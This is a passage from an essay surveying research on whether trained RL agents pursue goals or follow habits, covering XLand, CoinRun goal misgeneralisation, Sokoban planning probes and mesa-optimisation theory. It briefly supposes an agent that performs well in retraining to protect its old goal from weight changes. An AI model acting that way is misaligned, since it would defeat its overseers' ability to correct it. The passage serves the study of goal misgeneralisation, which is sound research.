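Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) measured such effects in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a partial reproduction that used much smaller networks and a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put a policy on real roads. Vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a weight of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the penalty made no difference. This makes sense if the policy weighs penalties against benefits, because leaving the road rarely gains a driver much and a modest penalty is enough to deter it. Vehicles with low collision weights also collided more often. About half of the collisions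 involved a vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of all pairs would include such a vehicle. A third input set each vehicle's target distance from the centre of the lane, and the vehicles mostly kept to it.

These results show that the inputs work as intended, but the policy was trained on the full range of weights and could have learned a separate adjustment for each one. Its ability to reach a destination by different means is better evidence that it pursues the destination. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked its usual route 156 metres ahead, it took another. A slim vehicle squeezes past an obstacle, a compact one makes a U-turn, and a larger one makes a three-point turn. If oncoming traffic doesn't leave room for a three-point turn, the policy drives around the block. It has no separate planning module, so the network itself must produce all this behaviour.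 A large enough repertoire of learned responses could do the same, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, but pursuit of the destination explains these choices much more simply.

What an input means to the policy can still differ from what it means to people. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy in CARLA, a standard driving simulator, with every penalty at its maximum. They looked at 110 red-light violations, most of which came from a difference in how CARLA and their own simulator define a violation. In about 16% of them, though, the policy had driven around the stop line by using the oncoming lane. In training, the penalty applied only to crossing the line, and the line covered only the lane that enters the junction. So the weight that people would call "respect for red lights" really sets the price of touching a line. Raising it would presumably make the detour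 more attractive. (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy rarely ran red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe the two groups modelled them in very similar ways.)

Sisask and colleagues also tested whether the policy was obeying give-way lines. They set up 63 scenarios in which two vehicles would collide if neither slowed down. In every scenario, one of them gave way. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the vehicle that gave way changed in only one scenario. The policy had never earned any reward for obeying the lines, and it seems to have been responding to the other vehicle instead. Hiding a cue from a frozen policy is an easy way to find out whether its behaviour depends on that cue, and the same test would have been very informative in hide-and-seek.

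### New tasks for the hide-and-seek players

Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek players further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls, because the players had no goal description that researchers could rewrite. They tested whether the players would learn faster than networks that started from random weights or had trained on curiosity alone.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Hide-and-seek players against the baselines | Effect of the phase they had reached |
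|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both | Steady improvement, 20% from the first phase to the sixth |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both | Some improvement |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both | Little or none |
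| Shelter Construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as a random start, but slightly slower to learn | Little or none |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity | Very good in the first phase, worse afterwards |

The shelter result is the most surprising. These players, which had built forts in hundreds of millions of games, took slightly longer to learn to build one around a cylinder than a network with no previous exposure to boxes did. Players from the first phase, which had only run and chased, did about as well at the two construction tasks as players from later phases.

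Baker and colleagues think the players' skills were entangled. The network may have learned to move boxes only as part of a larger pattern that also involves opponents and the time left to prepare, so further training can't easily separate out the skill of moving boxes. They suspect that the gains on the other tasks came from reusing the network's representations of its surroundings, and that its skills would have been much harder to reuse.

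This fits a behavioural repertoire quite well. If the players had a general understanding of how to enclose things, we'd expect it to help with the cylinder. But the experiment has two weaknesses as a test of their goals. First, before the further training, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random weights, which removed the last step between what the network had learned and what it did. (In Object Counting, they froze the rest of the network and trained only a new output.) Second, a hider that builds forts to stay out of sight has no reason to enclose a cylinder. Further training would have to teach it to, and an old goal could slow that training just as an old habit could. So we can learn from these tests which skills the network could reuse, but rather little about what the players had used them for.

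### Retraining an XLand agent in half an hour

XLand agents were much easier to retrain. Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent on each of a selection of the hand-made tasks for another 100 million steps, or 0.05% of its original training. Each run took about 30 minutes. They measured the results against the maximum of 900 rewarded steps.

| Agent | Share of the 900-step upper bound |
|---|---|
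| Trained from scratch on the task for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent with no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million further steps | 77% |

Even a perfect player would fall short of 100%, because it needs time to reach the objects. Agents trained from scratch earned no reward on most of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%. This average can be much larger than the rise from 39% to 77% implies, because a task on which the agent starts with very little reward can improve many times over.

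The XLand agent had clearly learned things that it could reuse. Half an hour of retraining was enough to redirect it, but this doesn't show that it had no settled goal, because easy retraining is compatible with all three descriptions. A goal-conditioned policy would need to learn only a few missing skills. An agent with a repertoire of useful habits could recombine them or add a new one. An agent with a unified goal of getting reward would pursue the same goal as before, by a better method.

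The agent also had no way to protect a goal. As far as we know, it had no concept of training. An agent that did understand training might perform well on the new task to avoid further changes to its weights, and so keep its old goal. A good score after retraining therefore shows that the agent can do the new task, but not that its old goal is gone.

### What retraining leaves behind

To test whether an agent has lost an old goal, we need to give it a choice that the new training didn't cover. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with 108 small agents trained from scratch. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Most of the agents were then trained for equally long to reach a new object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two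 objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

Nothing in training had rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects, but they did. To measure this, Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent, and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

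If A's score is one point above B's, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B's score is also one point above C's, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time.

The agents also kept some of their old preferences. For example, an agent trained on blue rings and then on red crosses tended to keep valuing blue things and rings to some extent, although neither was rewarded any longer. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore considerably change what the agent preferred at the end.

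So an agent can perform well on its new task and still have preferences from the old one that appear only when it has a choice. This makes XLand's fine-tuning scores even weaker evidence about goals. However, XLand agents, unlike the maze agents, are given a goal description to follow, so old preferences may matter less in XLand.

A consistent ranking doesn't prove a unified goal either. If the network has a separate pull towards each colour and shape, and the pulls add up, it will rank red crosses above red rings and red rings above blue rings without pursuing any further outcome. Brown and Young's model works in roughly this way. It describes an agent with a few numbers, simulates how training would change them, and predicts the agent's later choices from its training history. This small model's success suggests that the agents' preferences are orderly but may be fairly shallow.

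### Moving the coin

The best-known demonstration that a competent agent can pursue the wrong thing uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. The agent sees only the screen and is given no description of its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then stopped the training and put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

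During training, getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward, and moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. The levels were otherwise very varied, but preventing the problem required varying the coin's position. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and higher percentages helped further.

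An agent can also get the coin without trying to, if the coin happens to be in its way. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a player that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, even though the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

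Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see the coin. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. This comparison is fairer because the same agent, unable to see the coin, would be just as good at avoiding monsters. The coin probably influenced the agents slightly, but far less than we'd expect if it were their goal.

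### A goal, or just a direction?

Describing the agent's goal as "go to the end of the level" may also attribute too much to it. Langosco and colleagues changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could walk through it. The critic (the value function) predicted the highest value when the agent was right next to the wall, and a visible coin had no detectable effect on its predictions. But the policy kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases. Since the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall while the policy it helped train had learned to move right, we can't infer an agent's goal from its critic.

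Moving right sounds more like a habit than a goal. Langosco and colleagues do propose a way to tell the difference. It asks which of two explanations makes the agent's path more probable:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R), where the agent is optimising some reward R
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d), where the agent is following some fixed rule d

Here τ is the path, and η is how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. If the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first number is larger on average, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, a path that went efficiently to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable under the first explanation. A path that got stuck after the starting point changed fitted the second better. But the method depends on the choice of η, and the calculation is impractical in environments as complicated as CoinRun,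 where the researchers judged by eye. They also say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a network learns to run its own internal search for ways to achieve an objective.

Their game with keys and chests is closer to the old worries, because the agents seem to pursue a means for its own sake. An agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. They behaved like the imaginary agent that still drags its plank when the ball is on the ground. Some agents even tried to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only show how many keys the agent is holding, so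 they seem to have been pursuing nothing more abstract than things that look like keys.

Which feature an agent latches on to can be hard to predict. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found the reverse with their crosses and rings. (Studies of what happens inside maze-solving networks are a separate kind of evidence.)

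### Training where the goals come apart

Preventing goal misgeneralization depends on the few situations in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can overlook them. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in all but a fraction α of the training levels, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly when the cheese is there, so it loses at most α on average, even if it gets nothing on the other levels. Training never finds the exact best policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can accept a mouse that ignores the cheese.

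Their alternative concentrates on regret, the shortfall from a perfect player's return:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and V is the average return. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose *worst* regret is smallest. In the simplest case, where the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within ε of that ideal must then have a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level is. The mouse that ignores cheese fails as soon as the training system finds one level where this costs it more than ε.

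In practice, the system trains the agent on a store of levels with high estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in three small grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third world, the threshold was about 1%. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method, which also creates new levels by editing existing ones, worked in every world at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

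The researchers gave that method the exact best score for every level, which wouldn't normally be available. A realistic system has to estimate that score, usually from the agent's best result so far, much as ATLAS does. In the game with keys and chests, the levels that mattered had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score on them by chance, and the system underestimated the best possible score. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. All of these methods also need informative levels that already exist or can be made by editing, and the reward has to be correct in those levels.

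AdA's training system, which used surprise as a stand-in for regret, may therefore have offered less protection than it seems to. If a mouse always goes to the corner and accurately predicts that it will get nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, it has high regret but no surprise on those levels. The system would be unlikely to show it those levels again.

Armstrong and colleagues used a different approach, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. Their agent looked at test levels without receiving any reward there and produced two candidate goals that fitted its training. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, but someone first had to recognize that the original training left the choice open. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and went back for coins it had passed. An agent that pursued the average of the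 two goals, without a person's choice, got the coin in 65.42%.

### Comparing the experiments

These experiments change different things, so a negative result in one can't rule out what another was designed to find.

| What researchers change | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The goal description, in mid-episode | Whether the agent keeps following its current instruction | Whether it would prevent a change that it saw coming |
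| The reward weights that the agent sees | Whether its trade-offs shift as intended | Whether it interprets the weights as people do |
| The network, by training it on a new task | Which skills it can reuse | What it pursued before |
| The choice of objects, after retraining | Whether old preferences survive | Whether they reflect a goal or a set of separate attractions |
| The position of the rewarded object | Which of two outcomes the behaviour follows | Whether the agent pursues that outcome or has a habit that leads to it |

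The XLand agent readily follows a new goal, but the CoinRun agent runs past the coin it was trained to collect. The XLand agent was given a description of its goal and had practised with a huge variety of goals and with objects in different places, while the CoinRun agent had no goal description and always found the coin at the end of the level. We can't tell from this comparison whether the description or the variety made the difference.

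Researchers could test this by combining the two designs. They could train agents with a goal description in which "purple sphere" is one of many possible targets, but always put the purple sphere in the same corner, then move it after training. If the agents went to the sphere, learning what the other words mean would have protected them from the misleading position. If they went to the empty corner, they would have learned "purple sphere" as the name of a place, and an agent could appear to follow instructions until someone moved the sphere.

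## Looking for goals inside the networks

An agent that pursues an outcome and one that runs on habits can behave identically in every test tried so far. Their networks may still work differently, so several groups have studied how an agent's network turns observations into actions. Some decode the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to see whether they reveal, for example, where the agent will go next. Others edit the activations while the network runs and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

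DeepMind's analysis of the XLand agent relies on decoding. The best editing experiments come from smaller networks that solve mazes and puzzles.

### XLand's goal-attention module

The XLand network has a part built specifically for following goals, which Stooke and colleagues call the goal-attention module. The network's memory receives the images and the readings about held objects, but not the goal. Another component reads the memory and predicts which statements in the goal are currently true. The module then uses the goal and these predictions as a query to retrieve information relevant to the goal from the memory. If the goal is to hold a purple sphere, that information might be the direction where the agent last saw one.

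When a goal has several options joined by "or", the module runs the query once for the whole goal and once for each option. From each result it estimates a value. An option's value is the reward the agent can expect if it sticks to that option until the end of the episode. The module then combines the results:

h = α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₀ is the result for the whole goal, h₁ to hₙ are the results for the options, and the weights α favour whichever has the highest estimated value. The agent acts on h, so an option that starts to look better than the others gains the most influence over what the agent does.

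The design relies on a simple fact about such goals. Anything that satisfies one option also satisfies the whole goal, so for a perfect player

V(whole goal) ≥ max[V(option 1), …, V(option n)]

The whole goal can be worth more than any single option, because the player may switch options partway through. Training pushed the network's estimates towards this pattern.

The module also affects how we should interpret the test in which the goal changed mid-episode. The agent's memory of the first part never contained the old goal. At most, it held a record of what the agent had seen while pursuing it. The agent did equally well with and without this memory, which suggested that the old goal had left no lasting aim there, but the designers had more or less ruled one out in advance.

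### Changing plans in mid-episode

In one test episode, the goal has three options. One is to get the black pyramid near the yellow sphere, and another is to get it onto the orange floor. At the start, the agent can see the pyramid and the orange floor, but the sphere is behind the agent. Its value estimate for the whole goal is closest to its estimate for the floor option, and it grabs the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds in, it sees the sphere. Its estimate for the sphere option rises sharply, the estimate for the whole goal follows, and the agent takes the pyramid to the sphere instead.

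Stooke and colleagues describe this change of plan as "hinting at intentional decisions". It counts against the idea that the agent starts a routine and runs it to the end. However, the module's design already favours the option with the highest estimate, so training only had to produce sensible estimates. Both plans also satisfied the same goal description, so the agent changed its method, not its goal.

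A useful test would have been to hold down the estimate for the first option and see whether the agent carried on to the orange floor. Without that test, a simpler habit could explain the episode, such as taking a held object to whichever relevant thing is easiest to reach.

The value estimates also don't always match the behaviour. When the XLand agent got its three cubes into a row that satisfied the goal, it stopped moving them, but its value estimate and internal activity still didn't look like those of an agent that had succeeded. Either something other than a high value estimate made it stop, or a small change in the estimate was enough.

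### What the XLand network represents

To find out what else the network represents, Stooke and colleagues recorded its activations over 30,000 episodes of test tasks. They used a Kohonen network, a method for drawing a flat map of complicated data. The map is a disc of units, each representing a typical pattern of activity. For every recorded pattern, the closest unit and its neighbours shift slightly towards it, so similar patterns end up near each other on the map. The researchers made separate maps of the memory, the encoding of the goal and the output of the goal-attention module.

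They then checked whether a pattern's place on the map revealed facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding something. Their measure was balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of true cases identified + share of false cases identified)

Suppose the agent is in a rewarding state 10% of the time. Always guessing that it isn't would be right 90% of the time, but the balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Stooke and colleagues counted a fact as represented if it could be predicted with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8.

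Being in a rewarding state passed this test, although the agent never observes its reward. So did being in a rewarding state while correctly predicting the relations that made it rewarding. But when the researchers tested for all the relations in the goal, including those in options the agent might not be pursuing, none of the three maps passed. They conclude that the agent has a good but focused understanding of its surroundings.

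The first result depended a lot on the designers' help. Training taught the network to check the statements in its goal. It also pushed the network's value estimates towards those of a second estimator, used only in training, that did see the latest reward. The agent still needed the skill of recognising success from images.

The missing relations are more interesting because training required those too. The agent may ignore options it isn't pursuing, or it may have been unable to see the objects involved, and getting every relation right is harder than getting a few right. This kind of map also captures the largest differences between patterns, so it can miss information that a more targeted method would find.

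About 90% of the time, the network's estimates for goals with more than one option followed the rule that the whole goal is worth at least as much as its best option. Training pushed the network towards this rule, so the result is less impressive than if the network had worked it out for itself. The network was also designed to separate the goal from the state of the world, so finding that separation after training is weak evidence that open-ended training produces it. Networks without this design are a better place to look.

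### Editing a maze-solver's target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. The network has no goal input and no special module for goals.

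The researchers first predicted the agent's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, they achieved 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps to get there. An agent that weighed effort would care only about the steps. Being drawn to cheese that looks close but is behind a wall is more like reacting to a sight, although the agent then navigates quite competently to reach it.

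About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a small picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that are active where the cheese is. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

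They also edited the channels by hand. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

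But the edit may not have changed what the agent wants. The channels show where the cheese is, so the agent may have "seen" cheese that wasn't there and been no more attracted to cheese than before. Another of their edits also suggests this. They recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted this difference, the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent any keener on cheese.

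A similar edit made the agent more likely to go to the top right corner. Both edits worked when the researchers applied them together, which suggests that the two attractions are fairly separate. They describe the network as having "multiple, context-dependent goals", though we could equally call it a small repertoire of two skilled behaviours. Either way, a single goal doesn't explain its choices, even within one kind of maze.

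The network represents the cheese, but the agent sometimes doesn't go to it. The CoinRun agent that runs past its coin may have a different problem. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that such an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. An agent can pursue the wrong thing because it never learned to detect the right one, or because something else attracts it more.

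### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The strongest evidence that a network trained from scratch can look ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board and processes each observation three times before it moves. It is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a simulator or a planning procedure.

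Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained linear probes, simple formulas for predicting a fact from the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

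The predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets when they are drawn on the board. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some change when they run into an obstacle. The predicted paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

They then built two sets of 200 levels. Every level had a short and a long solution, and the researchers edited the activations to make the network represent the long one. In one set, the solutions differed in the agent's route, and the agent took the long way in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. Random edits of the same strength did this about 30% of the time. In the other set, the solutions differed in a box's route, and the edits worked in 56–81% of attempts, against 4–32% for random edits. Changing the represented paths changes what the agent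 does, so the paths aren't just a by-product of its decisions.

Editing was less reliable in harder levels. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and tested several probes on 24,000 moments from difficult puzzles. They scored the probes' predictions with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

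| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the move as intended | Best of several alternative edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Which box comes next | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Which target comes next | 54% | 5% | 13% |

The probe for the next box is right quite often, yet editing the activations it reads hardly affects the agent. The main weakness of decoding is that an activation can correlate with the next move without helping to cause it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that probes mainly show that information is present, while interventions mainly show that behaviour depends on it.

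A critic may also have information that the policy doesn't use. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed an agent's observations in the game Crafter one thing at a time and recorded how the critic's value estimates responded. They conclude that the value function had learned an implicit model of the game. But in CoinRun the critic and the policy had learned different things, so we can't infer what guides an agent's actions from a good model in its critic.

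In Sokoban, the edits mostly failed when the new move would have got a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it. This looks like an agent returning to its goal after being pushed off course, but the researchers suggest a more mundane explanation, that they had edited one square while the rest of the network's activity still contradicted the change.

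The agent also seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The predicted plans are worse than usual when these circles begin and improve faster during them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The circling, which could easily look like confusion from the outside, is thus instrumental behaviour, or at least a habit that training kept because it helped with planning.

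### How the plans form

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that they did not need probes, because many of the network's 96 channels directly represent movement in one direction. They call these path channels. If the "push right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will go right.

A plan develops in four steps:

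1. The network activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turn corners where necessary.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. Where two paths compete for a box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

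To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers repeatedly erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86% of cases. Making the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

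The 2024 study found little evidence that the network compared plans, and its probe for the value of a plan failed. The later study found two paths active at once and a mechanism for choosing between them. So a failed search for something inside a network is rather weak evidence that it isn't there. This is also a reason to be cautious about the relations that seemed to be missing from the XLand network.

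The DRC's design makes planning easier. Its memory is laid out like the board, so it can easily represent paths there, and it processes each observation several times, so it can extend those paths. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network playing Sokoban, and in a DRC playing a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

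### Planning without a unified goal

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that their network is a mesa-optimiser, with a goal and internal reasoning of its own. They find that its learned values differ from its reward. The reward penalises every step, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two routes.

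I think they are right about the internal reasoning. A repertoire of fixed responses is a poor description of a network that assembles a new route for each puzzle, drops it when it hits a wall and takes extra time when the route isn't ready. (Each step of the process is a simple local rule, so a repertoire and a planner can be the same network described at different levels.)

But an agent can plan how to reach an outcome without having a unified goal, which would mean pursuing the same outcome across different tasks. The Sokoban agent has only had one task. Its paths start from whichever squares the picture marks as targets, so a different picture gives it a different destination. The same planning machinery could work in an agent that always pursued one outcome or in one that followed whatever instruction it was last given. An agent could also have a single lasting preference but no ability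 to plan, and move towards whatever resembled what it preferred.

### Exploration as a search for the goal

Something like the last case occurs in single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, which gives an agent one state to reach, such as a particular spot in a maze, and no reward at all. The agent still explores effectively and learns useful skills before it first reaches the goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*.

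The network turns each state s into a list of numbers, ψ(s), which we can picture as an arrow of length 1. Training makes the arrow for a situation resemble the arrows for states that followed it, and differ from those for unrelated states. The agent then prefers actions that seem to lead towards the goal state g. Under an assumption about how well training aligns the arrows, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximising

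ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …

Each product is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The agent therefore acts as though it were rewarded for being in states that resemble the goal in its own current representation.

At first, the network represents every place with nearly the same vector, so every place resembles the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training makes their vectors easier to tell apart by removing what they have in common, including their resemblance to the goal. Places the agent hasn't visited still resemble the goal, so it goes there next. Once it reaches the goal, the vectors for places along the successful route become similar to the goal's, and the agent keeps using that route.

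The researchers tested this account by changing the representations in a maze with four rooms. When they gave a patch of one room the same arrow as the goal, the agent visited that room much more. It often detoured to the patch even in episodes when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite arrow, the agent avoided the room and took other routes to the goal. In this version the policy is a separate network that learns from the critic, so the edits probably work by changing what the policy learns. That would make them more like a change of reward than like the edits to the finished maze and Sokoban networks.

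The same exploration appeared when Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the neural network with a table that stored one vector per state. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience when the table stored a separate number for every pair of states. The exploration thus comes from representing many states compactly, and it doesn't require a neural network.

This suggests another possible explanation for AdA's experiments. An agent might explore because unfamiliar places still look to it like its goal, even if it doesn't value novelty, plan for later trials or hedge between options. Nobody has shown that AdA works this way, and the contrastive study covers only tasks where the agent has to reach a particular state. In those tasks, though, the agent looks curious because it is pursuing a single goal without yet knowing where that goal is.

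### Looking for one preference across tasks

None of these studies has found a preference that one network applies across different tasks. Most couldn't have, because their networks had only one kind of task. The contrastive agent comes closest to having a single goal, but its designers supplied that goal, and the training method directs everything towards it. There is also no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes.

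The XLand network is the only one here that was trained on a huge variety of goals, and it contains a candidate for a unified goal. Its activity shows whether the agent is in a rewarding state, whatever the current goal is. If the agent pursued that internal signal for its own sake, it would have a single goal, roughly "my current goal is satisfied", and would fetch spheres or hide from opponents as a means to it. But a goal-conditioned policy, which only pursues the goal it is given, also needs to detect success, so we'd expect to find the signal in either kind of agent.

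Editing could help to tell them apart. Researchers could switch the signal on while the purple sphere is still across the room. If the agent stopped looking for the sphere, that would show that the signal controls when it stops, but either kind of agent might use the signal that way. A better test would give the agent a way to trigger the signal without satisfying its goal, such as standing on a certain tile, and enough experience, with its weights fixed, to learn what the tile does. An agent that pursued the signal would go to the tile whatever its instructions were. One that only used the signal to check whether it had met its goal might stop if it wandered onto the tile, but it would have no reason to seek the tile out.

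## What theory says reward training should produce

The studies so far haven't found a single goal that a trained network pursues across different tasks, and it isn't obvious that we should expect one. Some theorists think that training on many tasks will produce a general procedure for finding ways to reach an outcome, because that's more efficient than learning thousands of habits. Others expect a collection of tendencies, because they think reward only strengthens behaviour.

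### Why many tasks might favour search

The argument for a general procedure comes mainly from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". A system counts as an optimiser only if it searches for actions or plans that achieve its objective. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, because its designer has already done the searching. A network full of well-tuned habits would be like the bottle cap, because training would have done the searching.

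In their toy model, the variety of tasks decides which kind of network training produces. Suppose there are N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do P bits of optimisation, where one bit rules out half of the remaining candidates. It can spend them on tuning habits, but then it has to divide them among all N tasks. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure, which contributes x bits to whichever task the agent is facing. Each task then gets

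(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this total largest.

For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 2 tasks, the best x is 1, so nearly the whole budget goes into habits. With 100 tasks, the best x is 50, and each task gets 75 bits from habits and 50 from search. With 1,000 tasks, the whole budget should go into search, which gives each task 100 bits, compared with 10 from habits alone.

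Search can also be more compact. A method for solving any maze takes up much less space than a list of every turn in a long one. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so Hubinger and colleagues think it might find the general method even if the agent trains on only one maze.

XLand has a huge variety of games, but they don't need completely different policies because they share their physics, objects and goal vocabulary. For example, a habit of walking up to whatever object the goal names helps in a huge number of them. The relevant N is closer to the number of separate skills the games demand, which nobody knows, so the variety of games alone doesn't imply that search should have a clear advantage.

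There are other reasons to expect habits. Training usually has far more computing power than the finished network has when it acts, so it makes sense to do most of the work in advance. Training also changes the weights in small steps, and half a search procedure may earn no more reward than none. A tight time limit on each action favours habits too, although a memory helps, because the network can spread a search over several steps. (The Sokoban player that walks in circles while its plan improves seems to do this.)

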